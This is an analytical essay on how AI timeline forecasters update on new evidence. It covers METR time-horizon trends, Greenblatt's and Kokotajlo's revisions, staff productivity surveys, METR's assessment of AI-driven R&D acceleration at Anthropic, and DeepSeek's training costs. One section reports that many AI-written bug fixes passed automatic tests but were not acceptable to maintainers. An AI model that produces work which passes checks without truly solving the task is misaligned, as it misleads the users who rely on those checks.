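By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared in METR's data, and Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This makes the argument about reinforcement learning less likely to be right, but doesn't refute it, because the argument allowed for a slowdown as late as 2027. Someone who discounted the trend because of that argument should now discount it less.

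Even if growth slows as the forecaster expected, they can't go back to the old date, because the slower growth would start from a much higher level. According to *METR Time Horizons*, two years of doublings every three and a half months leave horizons about ten times as long as doublings every seven months would have.

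## What the level reached says apart from the slope

A forecaster can predict a new model's score exactly and still not know what the model will be able to do. Before Claude Opus 4.6, nobody had worked with an AI that had a 12-hour time horizon, so nobody knew how much of a programmer's job it would take over. Forecasters still had to guess what level the milestone requires, because the waiting-time formula depends on that level and no existing AI has reached it. Each release that reaches a higher level lets them check the guess against a real model, so even a model that lands exactly on the trend line can change the estimate. If the model is more useful than they expected at its level, the milestone probably requires less than they thought, and the estimate should shorten. If it is less useful, the estimate should lengthen.

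### Kokotajlo's lower threshold

Kokotajlo and colleagues say Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon required for Automated Coder from three years to one because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6." Growing from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time, the cut shortens the wait by a little over six months, whatever the present horizon is.

Lowering the threshold brings the forecast date forward by less for someone who expects growth to speed up, because it removes the last doublings, which are the quickest. If the horizon starts at one hour, the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the same cut brings the date forward by only about two months. In the group's forecasting model, doubling times usually shorten somewhat, so the lower threshold probably explains a small part of the move from late 2029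 to mid-2028.

### Greenblatt's revision in April 2026

After GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at 15%. In April 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised it to just under 30%. Some of his reasons concerned the pace of progress. Opus 4.5 and then Opus 4.6 had beaten his expectations, and he expected companies to use much more computing power for training in 2026. Another reason was that he had been wrong about what existing models could do.

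Greenblatt was surprised by AI's progress on very large programming projects that need few new ideas and whose results are easy to check. He had expected the 50% time horizon on such projects to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. By March it seemed to be about twenty times as long, between a month and several years of human work. That is a fivefold difference, or 2.3 doublings. At the 3.5-month doubling time he gives for METR's tasks in 2025, AI was about eight months further along on these projects than he had thought. He could not have seen this on METR's chart, which covers different tasks.

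Greenblatt attributes the long horizons to the way AI agents work on such projects. An agent writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes what fails and repeats this until its budget runs out. It still makes bad decisions, but the tests catch many of them, so few ruin the project. Companies can also train models directly on these tasks because tests can check the results.

He tried this on two software projects that would take people three to thirty years of work. After one or two hours of written guidance and some reminders to keep going, the agents completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them, although the code quality was low. He also gave the same system a hard AI research task, which was to improve something people had already optimised well. It made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress, mostly because it was bad at finding ideas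 and choosing between them.

One reply is that the big projects are easy to divide. A year of programming may consist of hundreds of small jobs, each with a test at the end, and an AI that can do all of them hasn't shown that it can handle one problem that takes a year to understand. Greenblatt accepts much of this. He notes that a lot of software is just many separate tasks, and that programs that depend on clever algorithms or on many computers working together are harder to build piece by piece. His trials also support the reply, since the same system did months of work on the divisible projects and about a week's work on the one that was harder to divide.

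The reply matters most for milestones that go beyond programming. Greenblatt thinks little of current AI research is like these projects, because most experiments are expensive to run or need good judgment to design and interpret. The parts that do fit include writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment and building internal tools. Very good performance on those alone would speed companies up moderately until something else held them back. He also finds that AI's judgment is poor in many fields and improves much more slowly than its general ability to carry out tasks. (Others are more optimistic. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project cited preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts in research judgment, on problems with checkable answers.)

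Greenblatt nearly doubled his probability anyway, partly because he had not expected AI to manage such projects yet, and partly because he saw the doublings on them speeding up earlier than he had predicted for AI in general. But that speedup is weak evidence about when progress in research judgment will accelerate, because acceleration should appear first where mistakes are easiest to notice and fix. The evidence supports lowering the required level for Automated Coder much more strongly than lowering it for full automation of research.

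### High scores and ordinary work

Models can also reach a level and be less useful there than forecasters expected. METR (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified, which counts a bug fix as correct if it passes automatic tests. Four maintainers, the people who approve changes to a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. They didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR measured the AI results against that baseline.

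Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. The approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score across five models. Some rejected fixes had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

A constant gap between the test score and the approval rate delays a milestone once, because the required score is simply higher than it seemed. A widening gap would delay the milestone more every year. METR's evidence is strong for a gap but weak for a widening one. The approval rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had led the field at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

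The models also had just one attempt at each fix, while a human programmer would usually revise the work after a maintainer's comments. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from autumn 2025, so a forecaster can't assume the gap is as wide for late-2026 models.

In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although the best models of the time could already fix 40% to 52% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified. That result was a stronger reason to lengthen timeline estimates then than it is now. In a second experiment, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) found that ten of the original programmers took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more), while 47 new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more).

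Even these results probably understate the benefit. METR assigned each task at random to be done with or without AI, and 30% to 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Others refused to take part. METR believes AI was speeding programmers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

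METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) has since used a design in which everyone works with AI. Researchers had eight hours of active work to make an AI training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released about four months later. Those with Fable 5 matched the others' eight-hour results in about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task and a clear score, and it doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Still, someone who raised the required level in 2025 because AI slowed programmers down should by now have reversed most of that change.

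Results from other paid work are lower but rising quickly. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the results. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index began. Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3% and Fable 5 15.8%. A forecaster who had assumed from benchmark scores that AI could already replace most freelancers should lengthen their estimate after seeing 15.8%, while one who remembered only the 2.5% should shorten theirs.

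METR (2026) similarly judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

### The fourfold survey for Mythos Preview

People who use a model at work can estimate how much its level of capability helps them in practice. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reports a survey in which staff put their productivity gain at about four times on average. METR (2026) describes the survey as a Slack poll of 130 people.

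In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt complained that Anthropic hadn't published the question behind the 4x figure or explained what it meant by productivity. The strongest reading is that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical staff worked four hours for every hour they work now, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. A much weaker reading is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. The weaker reading can be true even if the strongest is far from true, because people give AI many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

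Greenblatt thought a fourfold gain in the strong sense very unlikely. His own rough guess was 1.55 times for all technical work and 1.75 times for research engineering. To convert such a figure into the pace of AI progress, he assumes that better algorithms account for two thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. If S is the staff's speed-up and the computing power for experiments stays the same, then

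pace of AI progress = 2/3 × S^0.55 + 1/3

The exponent is below one because faster staff still share the same computers. Progress runs about 1.75 times as fast as without AI when S is 4, and about 1.2 times as fast when S is 1.55. Greenblatt is unsure of the exponent. Values of 0.3 and 0.7 also seem plausible to him, and would make progress 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast when S is 4.

If he came to believe the fourfold figure, his median wait for Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3. Almost all of that change would come from learning that AI was already closer to the milestone than he had thought, and very little from expecting faster progress from now on. The same measurement could also lengthen estimates. Greenblatt guesses that some people at Anthropic would expect a later date if they learned the gain was much smaller than they believed.

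METR's own survey of 349 technical workers, from early 2026, supports his doubts about the wording. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on how METR asked. METR's staff, who knew about its earlier findings on overestimated gains, gave the lowest answers of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on at least two questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

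Records of real work have the same problem. METR (2026) analysed the coding sessions of seven of its technical staff and estimated that AI made them 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on their real productivity gain, because the estimate covers only work for which they chose to use AI.

Another argument supports a higher figure than Greenblatt's. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree. Kwa's argument assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and the maintainers' reviews give some reason to doubt that.

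### Coding speed-up and revenue as anchors

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project stopped relying only on time horizons to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be. Lifland and colleagues cite the unknown required horizon and strong disagreement about how much the doublings will speed up before AI reaches it. They added two measures, how much AI speeds up programmers at leading companies and the revenue of the leading AI company.

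They came to prefer the speed-up. AI that gives no help has a speed-up of 1, so they subtract 1 and assume the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 at Automated Coder. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This method is much less sensitive to the required level. The group's full model puts the speed-up at Automated Coder at 32 instead of 20, which would add only three and a half months. The present level matters far more:

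| Coding speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Wait until the speed-up is 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | METR's second experiment, new recruits | 44 months |
| 1.2 | METR's second experiment, original programmers | 33 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 months |

The group has therefore replaced one uncertain input, the required time horizon, with another, the present speed-up. The change is still worthwhile because researchers can measure the speed-up with better surveys and experiments, but can't measure the required horizon until an Automated Coder exists.

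The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's surveys, in which the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting one gives the gain, which rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The group lengthened this to about three and a half months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, deferring to colleagues who thought growth was slower. If staff always exaggerate the gain by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of the present level is too high.

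Revenue is a much less direct measure, since it reflects how much customers will pay for AI. The group found that the leading company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and each forecaster then guessed what revenue would correspond to Automated Coder. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much of its computing power a company uses to serve customers, so it can rise even if the models don't improve.

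All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, and his overall median was November 2027. He took the agreement as some reason for confidence, but it is a weak one because the same person chose the inputs for every method. The group says it tried not to look at the results while choosing, but concedes that it may have favoured its existing views without noticing. The forecasters also reached different dates with these methods, as Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

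### Whether an impression can justify a new threshold

A sceptic could object that "impressiveness" is too vague to change a number. Kokotajlo divided the required horizon by three, and the published explanation includes no reason for choosing three rather than two or ten. Greenblatt calls his probabilities unstable and says he moved a moderate amount towards longer timelines in one week just by thinking more. Users can even be wrong about the direction of an effect. In METR's first experiment, the programmers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

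Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. In Kokotajlo's forecast, Opus 4.6's score had already raised the present level and supported a shorter doubling time when the impression the model made lowered the threshold. Lowering the threshold is legitimate only if the model was more useful than one would expect *from a model with a 12-hour horizon*. A forecaster who lowers it simply because they are impressed by how far AI has come is counting the level again.

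However, the old threshold was also an impression, and people formed it before they had used a model nearly this good. Keeping it would mean choosing the less informed of the two guesses.

When a threshold is this uncertain, fairly weak evidence can move the median estimate a long way. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that Automated Coder requires a horizon of one, three or nine years, so the median is three. A new model then finishes a project, and this result is 1.7 times as likely if the requirement is one year as if it is three, and 1.7 times as likely if it is three as if it is nine. The probability of one year rises from 33% to 52%, and the median drops to one year. But at four months per doubling, the average wait falls by only about two months, while the wait based on the median falls by about six. Equally strong evidence for a longer requirement would have raised the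 median to nine years.

The best safeguard is to write down expectations before the release. A forecaster can list the projects that a model with the score predicted by the trend line should be able to finish, estimate how much it should speed up programmers, and decide how far better or worse results would move the threshold. The rule about expected evidence applies here too, so anyone who would lower the threshold after an impressive model has to be willing to raise it after an unimpressive one. Imagining what a model at a given level would be like to work with can be hard, but people can practise. METR's *Notes* describe an exercise in March 2026 in which its researchers simulated having AI with a horizon of about 200 hours.

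Forecasters need results they can compare from one model to the next. Giving every new model the same real jobs, as Hong did with Epoch AI's work, is better than collecting demonstrations that spread online. Judges shouldn't know who did the work. For surveys, METR recommends asking how much more value people produce, and asking managers or productivity researchers, not only the staff. Greenblatt would prefer to ask employees who understand exactly what the question means, ideally through an outside organisation.

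By these standards, Greenblatt's revision is better supported than Kokotajlo's. Greenblatt published his expected gap of four before he saw a gap of about twenty, and he described the trials that changed his mind, including the one that went badly. Kokotajlo's lower threshold may well be more accurate than his old one, but without a record of what he expected from a model like Opus 4.6, nobody else can check whether a threefold cut was right.

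## What it took to stay on the line

A model's score doesn't show how much effort went into reaching it. Two companies can reach the same point on a trend line, one with its usual resources and the other by using up most of its spare computing power. A forecaster who knows this should expect less progress from the second company next year.

Economists have studied the same problem in computer chips. Moore's law is the observation that chip density doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that this doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s, an increase that a chart of chip density doesn't show. The number of researchers therefore doubled roughly every eleven years, while the average researcher contributed less and less. Bloom and colleagues found rising effort and falling productivity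 in every industry they examined.

Moore's law lasted for decades because chipmakers kept adding researchers. So a trend's dependence on growing inputs is not in itself a reason to expect it to break. The usual growth in inputs is already part of the trend line. A timeline estimate should move when an input grew much faster or slower than usual, especially if it can't do so again.

### How the inputs combine

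AI progress depends mainly on computing power, human researchers, research done by AI, and better methods, which come from the other three. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats capability as the product of the computing power used in training and how efficiently methods use it, so the two contributions add on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose, as Ryan Greenblatt does, that better methods normally account for two thirds of progress and larger training runs for the rest. Of the 14 points the ECI gains in a year, about 9.3 then come from methods and 4.7 from computing power. In the table, three companies each gain 14 points in a year, so all three are exactly on trend. Next year, computing power grows at its usual rate for all three, and their methods improve as fast as they did this year.

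| Growth in training compute this year | Points from compute | Points from methods | Gain next year | Wait for 42 more points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usual | 4.7 | 9.3 | 14 | 3 years |
| Twice the usual number of doublings | 9.3 | 4.7 | 9.3 | 4.5 years |
| None | 0 | 14 | 18.7 | 2.25 years |

Someone who sees only the scores would give all three companies the same date. The reinforcement learning boom described in *METR Time Horizons* is a real example of an input that may have grown unusually fast and can't keep up that pace.

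Progress may depend on computing power even more than the table assumes. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model investment in computing power as also leading to better methods. They conclude that computing power and the time horizon must grow at proportional rates, because both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. If computing power grew half as fast, the time horizon would take twice as long to double, and growing from 27 hours to 2,000 would take about 45 months instead of 22. However, their model assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress by improving its own software without more computing power, which became the main point of dispute in 2026.

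### Todd's four explanations for spring 2026

When Mythos Preview came out well ahead of Anthropic's own trend, Todd considered four possible causes. The table shows what a forecaster would expect next under each one.

| Explanation | The next releases | The longer trend |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance, or Anthropic catching up with its rivals | Back near the industry's line | The old slope |
| An unusually large training run | Little further gain at the same size | The old slope, perhaps after a slow period |
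| General skill at long agentic tasks | Above trend on agentic tests, less so on others | Continued acceleration on agentic tests |
| AI-assisted research | Above trend on many kinds of test | A steeper slope as AI gets better at research |

Todd thought the most plausible explanations were chance and a large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests the model was about five times as large. A company can't increase model size that much every two months.

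Lifland argues for eventual acceleration on the grounds that the ability to plan and correct mistakes carries over to longer tasks. The case for general skill rests on the same argument. A commenter objected that people don't work like this, since a junior programmer who can finish a multi-week feature alone is still not ready to guide a million-line project.

Todd doubted that AI-assisted research explained Mythos, which looked like six months of progress in two, because AI would have had to triple the pace. In February, Anthropic's researchers said Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, and Todd suspected even that was too high. By Greenblatt's formula, a twofold gain in labour makes progress only 1.3 times as fast, and tripling the pace would take a gain of about twelvefold, far more than anyone was reporting.

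The next release, Opus 4.7, landed back on Anthropic's old trend line. The earlier departure from that line could have been chance, but it could also have come from a large training run if Opus 4.7 was a smaller model. The question mattered because Todd expected something like AGI in three to four years if existing trends continued, and in one to two if they accelerated.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

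In November 2026 forecasters got much better evidence about the inputs from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic let outsiders study its research from the inside. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

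METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gives 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

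Much of the evidence for a steeper slope comes from models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change of slope afterwards, but the internal models don't fit that pattern. An outsider could therefore have seen successive public releases stay near the old slope while progress inside the company was speeding up.

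A jump and a steeper slope could both be real. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) replotted the published scores and found that they fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. If so, a large training run could explain the jump, but something else would have to explain the slope.

METR guesses that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. It also reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

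Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together, so full publication might not end the disagreement.

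#### How much work AI would have to be doing

Cotra calculates that if METR is right, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Training compute is growing no faster than before, so better methods must account for all the extra progress and must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Developing them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the output of new methods grows with the square root of labour, so doubling or tripling that output takes four to nine times as much labour.

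The figure rises further because of the pattern Bloom and colleagues found in chips. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, and each new one takes more work. Cotra roughly estimates that researchers now need to be about ten times as fast, as if they had ten days for every day outside the company. Anthropic's staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

According to Cotra, AI labour now sustains progress at Anthropic as extra researchers did at chipmakers, and its contribution must keep growing just to maintain the new, doubled rate.

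#### Objections to the 80%

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the calculation leaves out an input. When AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments, which is separate from the computing power it uses to train its final models. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's assumption that

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

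Making software progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone takes 5.3 times as much labour. If experiment compute grows too, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Labour then explains 55% of the joint effect, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. This matters for forecasts because AI labour may be much easier to multiply than chips. However, Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of how it used its chips.

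In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour is needed to explain the break. The industry's speed-up with reasoning models in 2024 came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their slope roughly doubled. Perhaps Anthropic just got the same benefit from reasoning training a year later.

This is a good objection to the public evidence. It fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and METR's view that non-AI causes played a large role in late 2025. It is harder to reconcile with METR's view that AI explains most of the acceleration *now*, but Anthropic redacted the reasons for that view. Future releases should help distinguish the two explanations, because Anthropic's slope should stay roughly constant if it benefited late from an existing method, but get steeper still if help from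 AI is growing.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

Five days after METR published, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. All the contributors now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

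The group takes METR's estimates to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast. (On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) The group's forecasts were less than three months old, and in the most aggressive version of its model, Kokotajlo's, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

A result that had a 4% chance of happening can raise the probability of a milestone by a factor of up to 25, while an on-trend release that had an 80% chance can raise it by a factor of at most 1.25. The group's revision is therefore not a precedent for revising after an on-trend release.

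The group revised the model by keeping its existing assumptions and discarding the simulated histories that didn't match METR's estimates, which is a direct way of applying Bayes' rule. In the histories with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date was later when the group also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because the speed-up grew more slowly in those histories. Simpler methods also gave later dates. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgment along a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

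A model that gave the result less than a 4% chance may be a poor guide to what happens next. The surviving histories come from the edge of the model's range of outcomes, and the group could not reach strong conclusions about why it had been wrong. The filtered forecasts also assume that METR's estimate is correct, which is uncertain. Someone who gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance beforehand would need evidence 24 times as likely with the speed-up as without it to reach even odds. The public AECI data, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, are surely weaker than that. The forecasts for 2027 therefore depend heavily on trusting METR's judgment of evidence that few others have seen, although the straight-line forecasts have some support from other sources.

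Other forecasters had less reason to change their estimates. Mowshowitz had already made his major revisions and now made only minor ones. He noted that six weeks earlier, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

### Earlier automation and an intelligence explosion

AI that can do all AI research might arrive soon without causing an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating after automation until it reaches superintelligence. Davidson (2026) considers the two separately in *Updates from METR report*. He updated strongly towards earlier automation, because AI was already better at research than he had realised and was improving faster. He updated only moderately towards an intelligence explosion.

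An explosion requires a feedback loop strong enough to accelerate progress even if computing power stays fixed. More capable AI adds to the total research effort, which then produces still more capable AI. Progress speeds up if each round of improvement leads to a larger one, and slows down if each leads to a smaller one.

Davidson thinks the link from capability to research work is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in test scores brought a large increase in useful AI labour. He thinks the link from research work to total effort is only a little stronger than he had believed. A shortage of computing power did not stop progress from roughly doubling, which rules out the strictest views of that bottleneck. But Davidson had always thought the bottleneck was more likely to appear later, when there is far more AI labour for each chip. Some new methods may also work only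 in larger training runs.

The cause of the speed-up affects what we can infer about the last link, from research effort to better AI. If the speed-up came mostly from reasoning training, as nostalgebraist suggests, a given amount of research produced more progress than expected, whereas if it came mostly from AI labour, there was more research. Someone who accepts that progress is faster therefore has to raise their estimate of how strong at least one link is, even if they reject METR's 80%.

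A forecaster could reasonably move their estimate for full automation a year or more earlier and still be unsure whether superintelligence would follow within months. Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without an intelligence explosion.

### Learning the inputs from outside

Most forecasters will never have METR's access, and companies' public statements can be too vague to replace it. In August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version of the same document for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2 and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. The public wording was accurate, but it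 would have been equally accurate if the estimate had been 1.2.

Staff surveys, though easy to publish, are hard to interpret. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating gains from AI. Experiments have become harder too. METR cut its pay for programmers from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it can't reliably time people who run several AI agents at once.

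Prices are harder for a company to present in a flattering way. A model's price is a clue to its size, as with Mythos. Todd also watches the cost of renting AI chips, which used to fall by about 30% a year but rose by 30% in four months in early 2026. If AI workers become more valuable, companies should pay more for the chips that run them. Todd estimates that a chip renting for $2 an hour can run about ten GPT-5-level workers, while an American office worker costs about $50 an hour, so rents could rise a long way. But ordinary demand for coding tools could also raise rents, so higher rents are suggestive evidence at best.

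From a graph OpenAI published, dprkay estimates that AI use by researchers at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to about $7,500 a day. At that rate it would pass $8 million a day within a year. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the listed price, only a few more doublings are affordable, so any progress that depends on this growth can't continue for long without cheaper AI. dprkay also wants to know how fast companies are hiring researchers and how much of their training compute already goes to reinforcement learning.

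Companies could publish much of this without revealing their methods. In Redwood Research's post on the Mythos survey, Greenblatt asked Anthropic to state how long staff had spent answering, and how large the company and its senior researchers believed the speed-up was. Mowshowitz goes further and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the evidence missing from METR's public report.

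## Whether dramatic but expected progress is news

AI observers Mowshowitz and Cotra reacted very differently to METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz thought the faster pace was "what has been obviously happening" and made only minor changes to earlier forecasts, while Cotra called the assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz still wrote that "we are running out of time," and both thought the situation was urgent.

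They could disagree about the news and agree about the urgency because a release, or a report about one, raises three separate questions:

- Does it change the date on which a forecaster expects the milestone?
- Does it change what people can do with AI today?
- Does it call for action now?

Even if the date doesn't change, the other two questions remain open. Suppose forecasters expect a rising river to cover a low road on Thursday and reach the town on Saturday. If the water covers the road on Thursday, the forecast for Saturday stays the same. But drivers can no longer use the road, and if a flood wall takes two days to build, the town has to start building it at once.

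A time horizon can work the same way. In the earlier example, a horizon of 27 hours that doubles every 3.6 months reaches 2,000 hours in about October 2028. Suppose a government wants a licensing scheme in place by then and needs 18 months to set one up. If a model with a 54-hour horizon comes out in mid-March 2027, exactly on trend, the government still has almost 19 months, which is enough. If it waits until the horizon doubles again in early July, it will have only 15 months and finish too late, even though neither model changed the forecast date.

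A planner who fully trusted the trend line would have known this in November 2026 and wouldn't need the release. But preparations cost money, and few planners are that certain. Someone who gives the trend an 80% chance of holding might sensibly draft the scheme, wait for the March model, and start only if it matches the trend. An on-trend release would then give them reason to start, even though it barely changes the expected date.

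### DeepSeek and the falling cost of training

On 27 January 2025, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17%, erasing $589 billion of its value. The Edge Singapore reported that this was the biggest one-day loss in US stock-market history and more than twice the previous record. Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia loses $589 billion in market cap* that the Nasdaq lost 3.1% and that Arm, Broadcom and Oracle each fell more than 10%. Investors were worried about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost.

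In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called DeepSeek's V3 model "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, and the comparable American models were about a year old. V3 was also weaker than those models, which he assumed should halve the expected cost again. If V3 matched the trend, it would therefore have cost about an eighth as much to train as the American models.

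DeepSeek reported that V3 cost $6 million to train, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's". If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 cost a fifth as much, whereas the trend implied an eighth. V3 was ahead of the trend only if Sonnet cost more than $48 million.

Amodei gave the fourfold rate after DeepSeek's releases, so V3 was not a test of it. In 2020 his own team had estimated that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about 30% as much as the American models, and a cost of one fifth would have been well ahead of trend. But the older figure excluded hardware improvements, and Amodei thought progress had sped up since. He also pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost every benchmark at about a tenth of the price. That is a fall of more than sixfold a year. Prices also depend on profit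 margins, but the evidence makes a fourfold rate at least plausible.

In the essay, Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027, and his estimate already assumed that costs would fall. For anyone who accepts the rate of decline he expected, a drop in costs that matches it is no reason to change the date.

He still considered the release geopolitically significant, because for the first time the company that demonstrated the expected saving was Chinese. He argued that American export controls on chips were even more important than a week earlier, because they could decide whether China would have the millions of chips that such AI would need. A cost curve doesn't predict which company will reach each point on it, so V3 could match the curve and still be surprising because a Chinese company made it.

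Whether this was a good argument for export controls is a separate question. Others could take DeepSeek's success as evidence that the controls had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, many of which it could have bought legally, and that smuggling millions would be much harder. V3's place on the cost curve does little to support or refute these claims.

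Investors can't value Nvidia just from knowing that DeepSeek-V3 was on trend, because Nvidia's value depends on how many chips it will sell. Amodei found the fall in its shares baffling because he thought companies spend any savings on training better models. Whether he is right about that doesn't depend on whether V3 was on trend. But investors who had expected costs to fall more slowly, or had expected less competition from China, did learn something.

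The timing suggests that investors were also reacting to publicity. V3 had been out for about a month when the shares crashed, following the release of R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on V3. Amodei considered R1 much less innovative than V3. It roughly matched OpenAI's earlier o1, so it hardly advanced the best capabilities available, though it showed that more companies could offer them. Amodei suspected that R1 got so much attention partly because it was the first such model to show users its reasoning.

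### Gary Marcus and the panic over Mythos

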